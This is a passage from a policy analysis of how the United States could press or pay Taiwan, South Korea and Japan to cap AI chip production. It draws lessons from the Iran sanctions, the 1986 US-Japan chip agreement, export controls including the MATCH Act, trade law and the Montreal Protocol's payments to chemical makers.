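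Military dependence can't explain the different outcomes by itself, because Japan depended on American protection as much as South Korea did. The United States used its strongest threats when officials believed a government was secretly trying to build a bomb. When the purpose was commercial and the owner was trusted, it asked for inspections and sometimes delays. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that nearly all states have agreed to disclose their nuclear energy facilities, even though negotiators worried about commercial secrets and industrial competitiveness. That is encouraging for inspections of chip fabs, but a production cap would subject trusted owners to something closer to the treatment Iran received.

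The United States has recently loosened its nuclear limits on South Korea, a trusted ally. The two countries' 2015 nuclear agreement opened a route for South Korea to enrich uranium up to 20%, subject to joint consultation and American agreement. *Expanding US-ROK Nuclear Cooperation* (Park 2025) describes this as a major departure from the one-sided terms of 1974. In November 2025 the Trump administration went further and announced support for "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. It also approved South Korea's plan to build nuclear-powered submarines. In the same package, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States. At the start of 2026 the two governments still had to negotiate how the enrichment would work.

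### Trading protection for fewer chips

The United States could press Taiwan, South Korea and Japan to cap AI chips by making its protection conditional on a cap, if Gerzhoy's conditions for such pressure hold. The first, military dependence, clearly holds for Taiwan and still largely holds for the other two. The second is harder to meet, because a cap would have to last for years and their governments would have to believe that every future president would honor the bargain. South Korea's Park Chung-hee had reason to doubt this when Carter moved to withdraw US ground troops within weeks of taking office.

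Threats also worked on nuclear weapons partly because the weapons were a substitute for American protection. Park wanted a bomb in case the Americans left. If they stayed, he lost little by giving it up. American protection does not replace the income from chips. That income is also far larger than the reactor credits Washington threatened to withhold from South Korea, which were worth $249 million, or perhaps $1.5 billion in today's prices. Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix earned about $142 billion in operating profit in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

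A threat to leave could also backfire. In a 2025 survey by the Asan Institute, a Seoul think tank, about three-quarters of South Koreans supported having their own nuclear weapons. Doubt about American protection started Project 890. If Washington raised that doubt again to limit memory chip production, it could revive the nuclear problem it solved in 1976.

Taiwan's chips may themselves protect it, an idea known as the "silicon shield". The journalist Craig Addison, who popularized the term in 2000, argued that the world's need for these chips would deter a Chinese attack. An attack would also hurt China, because its own companies buy chips from Taiwan.

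Taiwan's chip industry probably protects it less than the term "silicon shield" suggests. The United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan in 1996, when TSMC was much smaller and did not lead the industry. American strategists also care about Taiwan's position on China's coast and how allies would judge a failure to help. Still, many Taiwanese take the shield seriously. The Trump administration wants domestic factories to supply 40% of American demand for advanced chips by the end of its term, and Taiwanese officials have called moving 40% of chip capacity to the United States impossible. The Stimson Center found that the American campaign had reduced Taiwanese trust in the United States and raised doubts about the shield.

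A cap's effect on the shield would depend heavily on how governments divided it. Suppose Taiwan makes 90 units of AI processors and the United States makes 10. If a cap of 70 cut both countries' output by the same percentage, Taiwan would make 63 units and the United States 7, so Taiwan's share would stay at 90%. If the same cap let American fabs grow to 20 units, Taiwan would make 50 and its share would fall to 71%. A freeze on new fabs everywhere could help Taiwan, because it would stop the factories in Arizona from replacing Taiwanese ones.

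Taiwan expects American help partly because Americans badly need its chips. The reasoning behind a cap would weaken this protection more than the limit itself would. An American government that considered AI chips dangerous enough to ration might worry less about losing their main source, and officials in Taipei and Beijing would notice.

Taiwan's chip industry also makes an American threat less believable. In 1988 the United States could punish Taiwan for building a plutonium plant without losing anything it wanted. To enforce a chip cap the same way, it would have to threaten not to defend the factories that supply Nvidia, Apple and most of its other large technology companies. Taiwan could reasonably treat that as a bluff, at least while those companies had no alternative supplier.

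Involving China would make matters worse. In 1982 the Reagan administration assured Taiwan that it had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. If Washington set chip limits jointly with Beijing, as Scher and colleagues propose, and made arms sales conditional on Taiwan's compliance, China would have an indirect say over Taiwan's weapons.

Offering more protection in return is more likely to work. For Taiwan, the most valuable offer would be a formal defense treaty, but that would need the approval of two-thirds of the US Senate, and China would almost certainly refuse to join a chip agreement that came with one. Faster arms deliveries would be more realistic. In 2025 Taiwan was waiting for roughly $20 billion of American weapons it had already ordered. A cap agreed among allies without China would leave Washington freer to offer both, though Chinese fabs would be outside the limits.

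Japan and South Korea already have defense treaties with the United States, so a promise to keep them would sound more like a threat than an offer. Washington would have to add something new. The 2025 package with South Korea suggests what that might be, because Seoul has wanted control over its own nuclear fuel since the 1970s and the United States can still grant or withhold much of it. American negotiators could offer quicker consent to enrichment in return for a limit on high-bandwidth memory, but that would loosen controls on plants that can make bomb material.

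## Trade and technology pressure on allied chipmakers

The United States can also put economic pressure on the countries that make AI chips, through tariffs on their goods and export rules that cut their fabs off from American machines and software. This is closer to the pressure that Iran faced, though Washington has been much milder with its allies. Its success with allies has depended heavily on what it asked for.

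### How sanctions pressed Iran

By 2011 the United States had almost no trade with Iran left to cut. It had banned imports of Iranian oil in 1987 and nearly all other trade in 1995. To press harder, it turned to secondary sanctions, which penalize foreign firms that deal with a sanctioned country.

The most powerful of these measures was part of a defense act that President Obama signed on December 31, 2011. Oil buyers usually paid Iran through its central bank. Under the act, a foreign bank that handled such payments could lose its accounts at American banks, and without those it could hardly do business in dollars. A country could exempt its banks by significantly reducing its purchases of Iranian oil, which the State Department reviewed every 180 days. Japan earned this exemption in March 2012, and South Korea and Taiwan in June. From February 2013, buyers also had to keep the money they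 owed for oil in accounts in their own countries, and Iran could spend it on little except local goods.

The European Union, which had bought more than a fifth of Iran's exported oil, stopped buying it in July 2012. It also barred European insurers from covering tankers that carried Iranian oil to other buyers. Most of the world's tankers were insured in Europe, so Japan's parliament passed a law letting the government insure shipments for up to $7.6 billion per ship. SWIFT, the Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, disconnected the main Iranian banks.

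Iran's currency lost more than half its value in 2012 and its economy shrank, but Iran kept adding centrifuges during these years. It accepted limits only after voters elected Hassan Rouhani, who promised to get the sanctions lifted, and after the United States accepted that Iran would keep some enrichment. The sanctions were probably necessary for the deal, but they did not produce it alone.

The sanctions on Iran's oil also needed many countries to take part, because Iran could have sold its oil to any large buyer that refused. Most buyers could cooperate because Iran's exports were under 3% of the oil the world used and other producers could replace them. The 2011 act required the president to determine regularly that other countries were supplying enough oil for buyers to cut back. No president could determine that other countries supply enough chips for buyers to cut back on Taiwan's.

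### Japan and the price of memory

In the mid-1980s Japanese companies took over most of the world market for DRAM. Prices collapsed, Intel stopped making DRAM, and American companies accused their Japanese competitors of dumping, or selling chips abroad for less than they cost to make. The two governments settled the dispute with the US–Japan Semiconductor Agreement of September 1986.

The US Commerce Department suspended its antidumping cases. In return, Japanese companies promised not to sell certain memory chips in the United States below a minimum price. The department set each company's minimum every quarter based on that company's costs. Japan's government agreed to monitor prices in other export markets and encourage Japanese firms to buy foreign chips. A confidential side letter recorded the American industry's expectation that foreign companies, which then had about 10% of the Japanese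 market, would win slightly more than 20% within five years.

Washington had asked for higher prices, but Japan's trade ministry, MITI, could not keep prices up while companies made more chips than buyers wanted. In early 1987 the ministry asked companies to cut output of 256-kilobit DRAMs, the main memory chip of the day, by a tenth or more. Such requests, known as administrative guidance, had no legal force, but companies seldom ignored them, and for a few months Japan limited its production of the chip.

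President Reagan decided that Japan was still breaking the agreement, and in April 1987 he imposed 100% tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. He left memory chips off the list because American computer makers needed them. By November he had lifted the tariffs that punished dumping, but those over access to the Japanese market stayed until a new agreement in 1991.

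The market price of a 256-kilobit DRAM more than doubled between 1986 and 1988. MITI's guidance was only one cause. Demand for computers was also booming, and companies were struggling to move to the next generation of chips. American computer makers paid the higher prices, and Japanese chipmakers made record profits. South Korea's Samsung also benefited, because it was just starting to sell DRAMs in volume and the price floors did not apply to it. By late 1987 MITI was letting output rise again.

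Many people in Japan blame the agreement for the later decline of the country's chip industry, whose share of world sales fell from about half in 1988 to about a tenth today. The agreement probably helped Samsung get started. But Japanese output kept growing for years afterward, and the decline had other causes, including heavy Korean investment and Japan's long slump in the 1990s. If the agreement did lasting damage, it did so by restraining one country's companies while others were free to expand, which is a good reason for a cap to cover every producer.

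European buyers objected when a deal between Washington and Tokyo made them pay more for chips. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that sets basic world trade rules. In 1988 a GATT panel ruled that Japan's monitoring and guidance had unlawfully restricted exports. Japan argued that its requests to companies were not binding. The panel found this irrelevant because the companies had strong reasons to comply and the system depended on the government. The panel did not accept the Community's second complaint, that Japan gave American chips better access to its market than European ones.

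### Chipmaking machines and the foreign direct product rule

American pressure has had longer-lasting results when Washington asked allies not to sell to China. In 2018 a Chinese company ordered an extreme ultraviolet lithography machine from ASML. After the Trump administration lobbied against the sale, the Dutch government let ASML's export license lapse in 2019, and ASML has never shipped such a machine to China.

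In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of chipmaking equipment to China, then spent months persuading the other main supplier countries to follow. Japan placed controls on 23 kinds of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring licenses for some of ASML's older deep ultraviolet machines that September. *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026) reports that some Japanese politicians and executives worried the controls would provoke Beijing and hurt firms with many Chinese customers.

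The United States backed its diplomacy with the foreign direct product rule, under which it claims control over goods made abroad with American technology, equipment or software. Foreign makers need an American license to send such goods to a restricted country or company. Steinfeld counted eight versions of the rule in 2025 in *Chips, China and Choke Points*, most of them written after 2018. The Commerce Department can extend the rule to new companies without asking Congress, and courts rarely overrule the department on national security.

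The US foreign direct product rule works much like secondary sanctions, which made foreign banks choose between doing business with Iran and keeping access to dollars. A chipmaker that breaks the rule risks losing the American machines it needs to run its fabs. In August 2020 the Commerce Department widened the rule to cover almost any chip made for Huawei, and TSMC stopped shipping to the company that September. Huawei had accounted for about 14% of TSMC's revenue in 2019. TSMC sold the capacity to other customers, and its revenue kept growing.

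In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that American officials were considering using the foreign direct product rule against ASML and Tokyo Electron if they kept giving Chinese fabs access to advanced technology. In December the Commerce Department added two new versions of the rule, one of them for chipmaking equipment. The equipment version exempted exports from the Netherlands and Japan, which had their own controls, but not from South Korea or Taiwan. Countries that adopted similar limits could therefore keep licensing their own exports.

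These controls have cost ASML less than it feared. Its total sales rose from about €21 billion in 2022 to €28 billion in 2024. Over the same period China's share of its machine sales rose from 14% to 41%, because Chinese fabs were buying as many unrestricted models as they could. That growth weakened the controls and annoyed American toolmakers, who cannot service equipment in China's most advanced fabs. ASML and Tokyo Electron still can, according to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*

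Under the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill in Congress, the Commerce Department would apply the foreign direct product rule to allies' companies if those allies had not made progress toward matching American controls within 150 days, according to a statement from the Office of Senator Ricketts (2026), one of the bill's sponsors. A March draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026), gave officials 60 days to identify the most important equipment. A version submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June allowed 90 days and added yearly updates for five years.

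The sponsors narrowed the bill under pressure from industry and allies. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* describes a version that would still stop foreign firms from selling equipment for restricted plants of three Chinese chipmakers. Servicing that equipment would require a license, but officials would no longer have to refuse it by default. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* doubts that Washington can bring allied rules into line in this way.

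The Dutch have become more openly resistant. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales were at risk, roughly a quarter of its 2025 revenue. In November 2026 the Dutch government called the MATCH Act's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners, according to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reported that the government objected on grounds of sovereignty as well as cost. The Dutch parliament then wrote to Congress that the bill could undermine the technological lead it is supposed to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026).

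### Korean fabs in China

The American measure closest to a capacity cap applies to fabs that Samsung and SK Hynix run in China. Samsung makes a large share of its flash memory, which stores data without power, in Xi'an. SK Hynix makes much of its DRAM in Wuxi, and in 2020 it agreed to buy Intel's flash plant in Dalian for $9 billion. These plants all depend on American equipment.

The United States exempted the plants from its 2022 controls, and in 2023 it let the companies import most American equipment indefinitely without individual licenses. The Trump administration ended that permission in August 2025. It would license equipment to keep the existing plants running but not "to expand capacity or upgrade technology", according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025). The bureau, which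 administers export controls, gave the companies 120 days to apply for licenses.

Near the end of that period, Washington granted Samsung and SK Hynix licenses covering 2026, according to Business Standard's *US clears Samsung, SK Hynix chip tool shipments to China for 2026*. TSMC received one for its Nanjing fab, according to Cao (2025) in *US Grants TSMC License for Chipmaking Tool Exports to China*. The licenses limit the quantity of equipment, and the companies must renegotiate them each year. In November 2026 SK Hynix was still negotiating its 2027 license, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix faces dilemma between Solidigm investment, Chinese plant expansion*.

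SK Hynix also wanted to install machines in an empty cleanroom, the dust-free hall where a fab makes its chips, at its Dalian site. It argued that this was not an expansion because the building already existed. Officials disagreed, though they did not formally refuse. A production cap would also have to settle whether filling an existing cleanroom counts as expansion, because many chipmakers have cleanrooms they have built but not yet filled. They could still install machines in them under a cap on buildings, but a cap on machines would leave some of these expensive halls empty.

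The company tried to bargain over the refusal. Its American subsidiary, Solidigm, was considering two flash memory plants in New York State, at a cost of about $45 billion, and made them conditional on permission for Dalian, whose profits would help pay for them. Its executives met Commerce Department officials nearly ten times from late August, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). On December 4, two people familiar with the matter said that Solidigm had dropped the New York plan, according to The Korea Times' *SK hynix drops $45 bil.-plus New York chip factory, sources say* (2026). A spokesperson for the state's governor confirmed this and blamed the Trump administration, but Solidigm said it had not decided where to build. Falling flash prices also played a part, so it is hard to tell how much the dispute over Dalian mattered.

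The limits have not stopped all improvement at the Chinese plants. Samsung and SK Hynix are spending more on equipment there through 2027 to upgrade existing lines, according to *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades* (Wang, 2026). Samsung said it was working closely with Washington on its upgrades, according to *Samsung и SK Hynix модернизируют свои китайские заводы по выпуску продвинутых чипов* (Kommersant, 2026). The line between maintaining a plant and upgrading it seems negotiable in practice.

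### Tariffs and Taiwan

The Trump administration wanted Taiwan to build new factories in the United States. In September 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that Taiwan and the United States should each make half the chips Americans need. Vice Premier Cheng Li-chiun answered that her team had not discussed a 50-50 split and would not agree to one, according to Digital Watch's *Taiwan rejects US proposal on semiconductor production split*.

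On January 15, 2026, the United States and Taiwan announced a deal in which Taiwan pledged $250 billion in investment and an equal amount in credit guarantees, and the United States agreed to limit its "reciprocal" tariff on most Taiwanese goods to 15%, down from 20%. Lutnick said that Taiwanese chipmakers that did not build in the United States would face 100% tariffs, according to The Decoder's *Taiwan agrees to $250 billion US chip investment as Washington cuts tariffs*.

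The deal also tied imports to American production. While a Taiwanese company is building a fab in the United States, it may import chips equal to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying any future chip tariff. Once the fab is finished, it may import 1.5 times the new capacity, according to the law firm Thompson Hine. A company with 100 units of capacity, 40 in the United States and 60 in Taiwan, could therefore import everything its Taiwanese fabs make duty-free. On this basis, Bernstein analyst Mark Li calculated that TSMC would avoid the tariff entirely with 40% of its capacity in the United States, the same share of Taiwan's chip supply chain that Lutnick wanted to move there.

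That formula rewards companies for building more, which a production cap would prevent. If governments froze the number of advanced fabs, TSMC could not raise its American share to 40% without closing fabs in Taiwan. Washington would have to drop the import formula or ask Taiwan to give up existing plants, which Taiwan has refused to discuss.

It is also unclear how much Taiwan conceded. TSMC had already committed to investing $165 billion in the United States, and Cheng said the $250 billion figure rested on companies' existing expansion plans. The Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-Taiwan Trade Agreement Leaves Major Questions Open* reported that earlier tariff threats had influenced some of those plans and that TSMC now intends to build up to 12 fabs in Arizona. Cheng also insisted that the most advanced manufacturing must happen first in Taiwan, and another minister promised that Washington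 would not "hollow out" the industry.

The American side of the bargain has kept changing. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the president had no authority to impose the reciprocal tariffs, which ended the tariff that Taiwan had negotiated down to 15%. The administration replaced it with a temporary 10% tariff due to expire on July 24, according to *Taiwan-US tariff talks stall as July 24 deadline threatens auto supply chains* (Shu, 2026). It then announced tariffs on goods from 60 economies, including 10% on some Taiwanese products, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs* (2026). The new tariffs rest on Section 301 of the Trade Act, which Reagan used against Japan in 1987.

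Cheng said the 10% rate was not final, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). The final rate would depend on a separate American investigation into whether Taiwan's manufacturers have too much capacity and produce too much. This investigation is the closest the US government has come to objecting to how much Taiwan produces, but the remedy is a tariff. American companies are also asking TSMC for more chips.

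In June the United States had still not issued its long-promised general tariffs on chips. Taiwan wanted to settle its duty-free quotas first, and Cheng hoped the tariffs would come as late as possible, according to CNA's *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026). In September Lutnick expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion of investment, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). Taiwan's own promised tariff changes for American-made cars were stuck in the legislature in July.

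### What the allies agreed to

| Ally | What Washington mainly demanded | What the ally or its companies did | Effect on chip or tool output at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, from 1986 | Higher prices for memory | Monitored export prices and cut memory output in 1987 | Fell for some months, then grew |
| Netherlands and Japan, from 2019 | No advanced chipmaking machines for some destinations | Required export licenses | Kept growing |
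| South Korea, from 2022 | No expansion of fabs in China | Accepted yearly licenses with quantity limits | No limit |
| Taiwan, from 2025 | New fabs in the United States | Pledged investment | Kept growing |

Washington has never made an ally shrink its chip industry at home for long. Demands about where companies sell and where they build were easier to meet because the companies could keep growing. TSMC replaced Huawei with other customers, ASML sold China its older machines, and TSMC's shareholders still earn money from a fab in Arizona. Demands about price can even increase the seller's profits, as they did in Japan.

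Japan's cut in 1987 is the only case in which an ally limited its output at home, and conditions were unusually favorable. Japanese companies had been losing money because they were making too many chips, and MITI's guidance let them cut together. Makers of AI chips and HBM have no such surplus now. But the chip business is cyclical, and some memory makers may soon want a cut. Flash prices fell in November 2026, and TrendForce expects supply to exceed demand in 2027, according to The Korea Times. Governments could negotiate a cap much more easily during a slump than during a boom, though it might not last through the next boom.

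The rule for Korean fabs in China has lasted longer, and Washington could in theory copy it in Taiwan and South Korea by licensing American tools to maintain fabs there but not to expand them. No advanced fab can easily replace its American machines, so this would slow new capacity even if the two governments objected. Washington could also use the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods that move between foreign countries. Most HBM travels from South Korea to Taiwan for packaging, so an American license requirement on that trade could limit the number of stacks.

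Both methods would be far harsher than anything the United States has done to an ally's industry. American toolmakers would lose some of their largest customers. Dutch and Japanese suppliers would have to join in, since their governments might otherwise help chipmakers find replacements. The foreign direct product rule would not cover chips that go straight from Taiwan to the United States, because export controls do not apply to American imports. Chipmakers could still raise output by improving yields or switching lines from phone chips to AI chips.

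### Mutual dependence and retaliation

The sanctions on Iranian oil were a refusal to buy, and the United States has much more power as a buyer of AI chips than it ever had as a buyer of Iranian oil. If Congress limited how many AI chips the four main American designers could order, production in Taiwan and South Korea would fall without any tariff or threat. American companies would bear much of the cost, and Washington would need its export rules to stop others from buying the spare capacity. But restraining its own industry first would make Washington's request to allies more believable.

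Tariffs are a poor tool for pressuring allied chipmakers. American buyers have few alternatives to Taiwan's most advanced chips, so they would have little choice but to pay a tariff on them. Reagan could punish Japan with tariffs on televisions and power tools because Americans could buy those goods elsewhere. A president today could put tariffs on Taiwanese or Korean goods other than chips, but those governments know the United States depends on their chips and would probably doubt that a president would let a dispute interrupt the supply.

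Allies also have ways to retaliate. In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan tightened export licensing on three chipmaking materials bound for South Korea. Korean chipmakers kept producing but spent heavily on finding other suppliers. Since the end of 2023, the European Union has had a law that lets it restrict trade and investment with a country that coerces a member state. A dispute over ASML could lead the EU to consider using that law.

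South Korea has used quieter methods. Its $350 billion investment pledge lowered American tariffs from 25% to 15%, but Seoul negotiated a $20 billion annual limit on payments, according to CNAS. By May 2026 it had announced no projects, and President Trump had threatened to raise the tariffs again. After American immigration officers detained some 300 Korean workers at a battery plant in Georgia in September 2025, several Korean companies paused or delayed investments. Lee (2026) argues that South Korea has leverage in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea*. Park adds that Washington cannot slow China much without the countries that make memory and chipmaking equipment.

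Cooperation among the chip-producing countries has been weak. Under President Biden, the United States brought Taiwan, South Korea and Japan together in a "Chip 4 Alliance", a forum whose four members are the ones a cap would need. CNAS found that many such forums met a few times and then faded.

Pressure would be much stronger if China joined it. The sanctions on Iran worked partly because China, Iran's biggest oil customer, cut its purchases in 2012. China is South Korea's largest trading partner and one of Taiwan's largest, and it supplies rare earths and other materials that chipmakers need. Under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted, the United States and China, South Korea's main trading partners, would both want the cap, so Seoul could not turn to one for relief from the other. Any American president would find it hard to use the same combination on Taiwan, because it would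 mean joining Beijing in economic pressure on the island.

### Trade law on quotas

Article XI of GATT, now part of the World Trade Organization's rules, bans most export quotas but not limits on production. The 1988 ruling on Japanese chips suggests that informal arrangements would also fall under the ban if they restricted exports in practice.

The WTO applied its ban on export quotas to China's raw materials in 2012 and to its rare earths in 2014. China argued that it was conserving scarce minerals, and it also limited its own mining. It lost the rare earths case largely because the quotas treated foreign buyers worse than Chinese ones. An export quota, which Taiwan or South Korea could impose under existing trade laws, would therefore be the easiest cap to adopt but also the easiest to challenge. A production limit that treated domestic and foreign buyers alike would be legally safer,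 even though nearly all the chips go abroad.

Governments also agreed in 1994 to stop seeking "voluntary" export restraints, in which one country presses another to sell less. These were common in the 1980s, when Japan limited its car exports to the United States. The ban targets deals that protect an industry in the importing country. A cap that restrained Samsung and SK Hynix while Micron expanded would look a lot like those deals, unlike a cap shared by all producers.

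GATT has exceptions for measures that protect human life and for national security. The security exception explicitly covers "fissionable materials or the materials from which they are derived", which includes the uranium limited by the Iran deal. Chips have no such exemption, so governments would have to argue that they were acting in an emergency in international relations or limiting goods meant for a military. WTO panels have claimed the right to review such arguments since 2019, and in 2022 one rejected the American security argument for steel tariffs. A UN Security Council decision would help, because GATT lets members carry out their duties to the Council.

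A lawsuit probably would not stop a determined group of governments. The WTO's appeals body has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019, so a losing country can usually block a ruling by appealing it. WTO members could also vote to waive the rules for a chip agreement. Trade law would matter more if the agreement left out large buyers such as the European Union. European companies would then pay higher chip prices because of a cap they had no part in writing, as they did for memory chips in 1987.

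## Compensation in place of sanctions relief

The JCPOA compensated Iran by restoring access to its own money and trade. Foreign governments had blocked Iran's reserves in overseas banks and cut its oil sales, and they agreed to stop. This cost them very little. In *Written Testimony of Adam J. Szubin*, the US Treasury's sanctions chief told senators in August 2015 that Iran's trading partners had "paid a significant economic price" for joining the sanctions, so ending them helped those partners too.

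The United States itself paid Iran only one large sum, $1.7 billion in January 2016, to settle an older dispute. The settlement returned $400 million that Iran had paid before its 1979 revolution for American arms it never received, plus $1.3 billion in interest.

### What Iran received

Iran's central bank held between $100 billion and $125 billion abroad, but much of it was tied up in projects in China or in loans that Iranian borrowers could not repay. Szubin estimated that Iran could use a little over $50 billion. Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2016) put the usable amount at nearly $60 billion, while Iran's central bank governor said it was $32 billion, according to Al-Monitor's *Trump administration welcomes financial watchdog’s Iran sanctions reprieve* (2017).

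Oil brought in as much again within two years. Sanctions had cut Iran's crude exports from about 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million by mid-2013, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2017). Exports averaged 1.4 million barrels a day in the Iranian year that ended in March 2016 and were back to 2.5 million two years later, according to the IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran 2018 Article IV Consultation* (2018). Iran's earnings from oil and gas exports rose from $26.9 billion in the first of those years to $49.8 billion in the second and $63.7 billion in the third. Over the second and third years combined, Iran earned about $60 billion more than it would have if earnings had stayed at the first year's level. Higher oil prices account for some of the gain.

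Iran's economy grew 12.5% in the year to March 2017, but most of that growth came from oil. The oil sector grew 61.6% and the rest of the economy 3.3%. The non-oil economy had grown only 0.9% in the first half of that year, partly because Iranian companies still had trouble getting finance, according to IMF (2017).

Some losses were permanent. Szubin estimated that Iran had forgone $160 billion in oil revenue since 2012, and nothing in the deal returned it.

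Iran also expected more from the relief than it got. The United States lifted its penalties on foreign companies but kept its own trade embargo, so Iranian banks still could not clear dollar payments through New York. Iranian officials complained that American measures over terrorism, missiles and human rights were limiting the benefits, according to PBS's *Iran will not get access to U.S. financial system under nuclear deal*. In April 2016 Szubin ruled out restoring the "U-turn" authorization, which had once let some dollar payments involving Iran pass through American banks (The Iran Primer's *Treasury on Outstanding Iran Issues*). Large European banks mostly avoided business with Iran. Iran Air ordered 180 airliners from Boeing and Airbus and received three.

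In March 2018 Iran's representative on the IMF's board described the nuclear deal's economic dividend as "so far small and uncertain". The United States left the deal that May. By April 2019 its renewed sanctions had driven Iran into a mild recession, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran Sanctions* (2019).

### How little Washington could give back

No one has frozen the reserves of Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, or stopped buying their goods, but Washington could lift a few smaller burdens it has imposed on them. South Korea exports roughly $120 billion of goods a year to the United States, so removing a 15% tariff on all of them would be worth at most $18 billion a year, and American buyers already bear part of that cost. Washington could also release Seoul from its pledge to invest up to $20 billion a year, which it made to get its tariffs lowered. That would be the closest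 thing to sanctions relief, although South Korea hopes to earn a return on some of those investments.

Together, the two offers would total less than $40 billion a year, while Samsung's chip division and SK Hynix earned about $142 billion in a single quarter. Most of the compensation for a deep cut would therefore have to be new money. At present, Taiwan and South Korea are instead promising to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in the United States.

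### Paying chemical makers to stop

Governments have paid for production limits before. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, they phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) used in refrigerators and spray cans. Richer members finance the Multilateral Fund, which helps poorer members comply.

China was the largest recipient. Its use of these chemicals rose more than 12% a year from 1986 to 1997, and making them was becoming more profitable, according to World Bank (2014). The World Bank, which ran the projects, at first financed companies one by one, which was slow and costly and gave China no control over national output. From 1997 the bank paid for cuts across whole industries. Companies bid each year for contracts to end production or use, and those with the lowest cost per kilogram won. The bank released money as companies met their targets,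 and inspectors certified that the companies had dismantled the old equipment.

The fund spent $440 million on this project through 2013, or about $2 per kilogram of annual production and use eliminated. China closed its last six CFC plants on July 1, 2007, two and a half years early.

India bargained directly. Down To Earth's *To fix the hole* (2000) reports that India asked for $250 million to stop making CFCs, the World Bank estimated the cost at $179 million, and the fund agreed to pay four companies $82 million over ten years. The companies received the money for keeping to production ceilings that fell each year (edie's *India gets $82 million to help get rid of CFCs*). India stopped making CFCs in 2008, also ahead of schedule.

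In 2013 the fund offered China up to $380 million to stop making HCFCs, a milder group of chemicals, by 2030. The agreement also covers factory capacity that China was not using (UNEP 2013). A chip cap meant to prevent breakout would need to cover idle fabs too, because they can restart.

The fund paid none of the four producer states. The United States and Japan contributed to it. South Korea counted as a developing country but agreed not to draw on the fund. Taiwan could not join the protocol but followed its rules because members could restrict trade with outsiders. Chemical companies could also sell substitutes for CFCs. DuPont, the American company that led the CFC business, spent more than $30 million on substitutes in 1988 alone.

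Paying producers can also encourage production. Under a separate UN climate program, companies in China and India earned credits for destroying HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make one of the HCFCs. The credits were worth so much that some plants appear to have made more of the gas in order to destroy it. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. Chipmakers who expected compensation based on their future output would have a similar reason to expand first.

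### Windfalls and the tax on them

The United States did not compensate its own CFC makers. In August 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) gave them tradable production rights based on what each had made in 1986. Because that year was over, nobody could raise output to get a larger share. Output of the two main CFCs grew 11% and 14% in 1987, so even a freeze at the 1986 level meant a cut. Chip output is growing much faster. If it rose 40% a year, capping it at the level of two years earlier would cut it by about half.

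The EPA worried that the extra profits companies made from the scarcity its quotas created would give them a reason to delay substitutes. It considered charging fees or auctioning the production rights, but the law was unclear. In May 1989, Hembra testified for Congress's auditors, in *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, that either method would probably end in court and that legislation would be a better way to capture the profits.

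Congress passed a tax on CFCs later that year. The rate was $1.37 per pound in 1990, about twice what the product cost, and rose to $4.90 by 1996, according to New Rules Project's *US domestic phaseout of CFC's*. The tax raised $360 million in 1990, according to ILSR, an American research group, and about $515 million in 1995.

If a quota already limits supply, a moderate tax does not have to raise the price further. Suppose buyers will pay $3 a pound for the permitted quantity and production costs $1. A tax of $1.37 would cut the maker's profit from $2 a pound to 63 cents, but buyers would still pay $3. A tax above $2 would raise the price and reduce output below the quota.

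Congress also taxed imports and refunded the tax on exports, so that American companies could compete with untaxed foreign ones. It taxed imported products made with the chemicals too, based on the amount used to make a comparable American product. A chip tax would need a similar rule, since many AI chips enter the United States inside servers.

American lawmakers taxed a windfall that went mostly to American companies, but the windfall from an AI chip cap might go to companies in Taiwan and South Korea. If Washington taxed imported chips, it would collect money that Taipei and Seoul could have taxed themselves, so the allies would have to agree on who taxes what.

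### Exempting other products

The Montreal Protocol does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use up as feedstock (raw material) for other products, such as nonstick coatings. This exemption made the phase-out cheaper. SRF, one of the four Indian companies that the fund paid, still uses the HCFC known as R22 as feedstock, according to IFC's *SRF 2022 Loan*. A chip cap could likewise limit only AI chips at fabs that make many products, leaving them free to sell other chips. The owner would then need compensation only for the difference in profit between AI chips and the chips that replace them.

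Governments assumed that only about 0.5% of the exempted feedstock would escape into the air, according to *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026). The actual rate is typically about 3.6% of production, according to Refindustry's *Industrial ODS feedstock emissions may delay ozone recovery*, and feedstock use grew 163% between 2000 and 2024. Reimann and colleagues estimate that leaks at the present rate would delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years.

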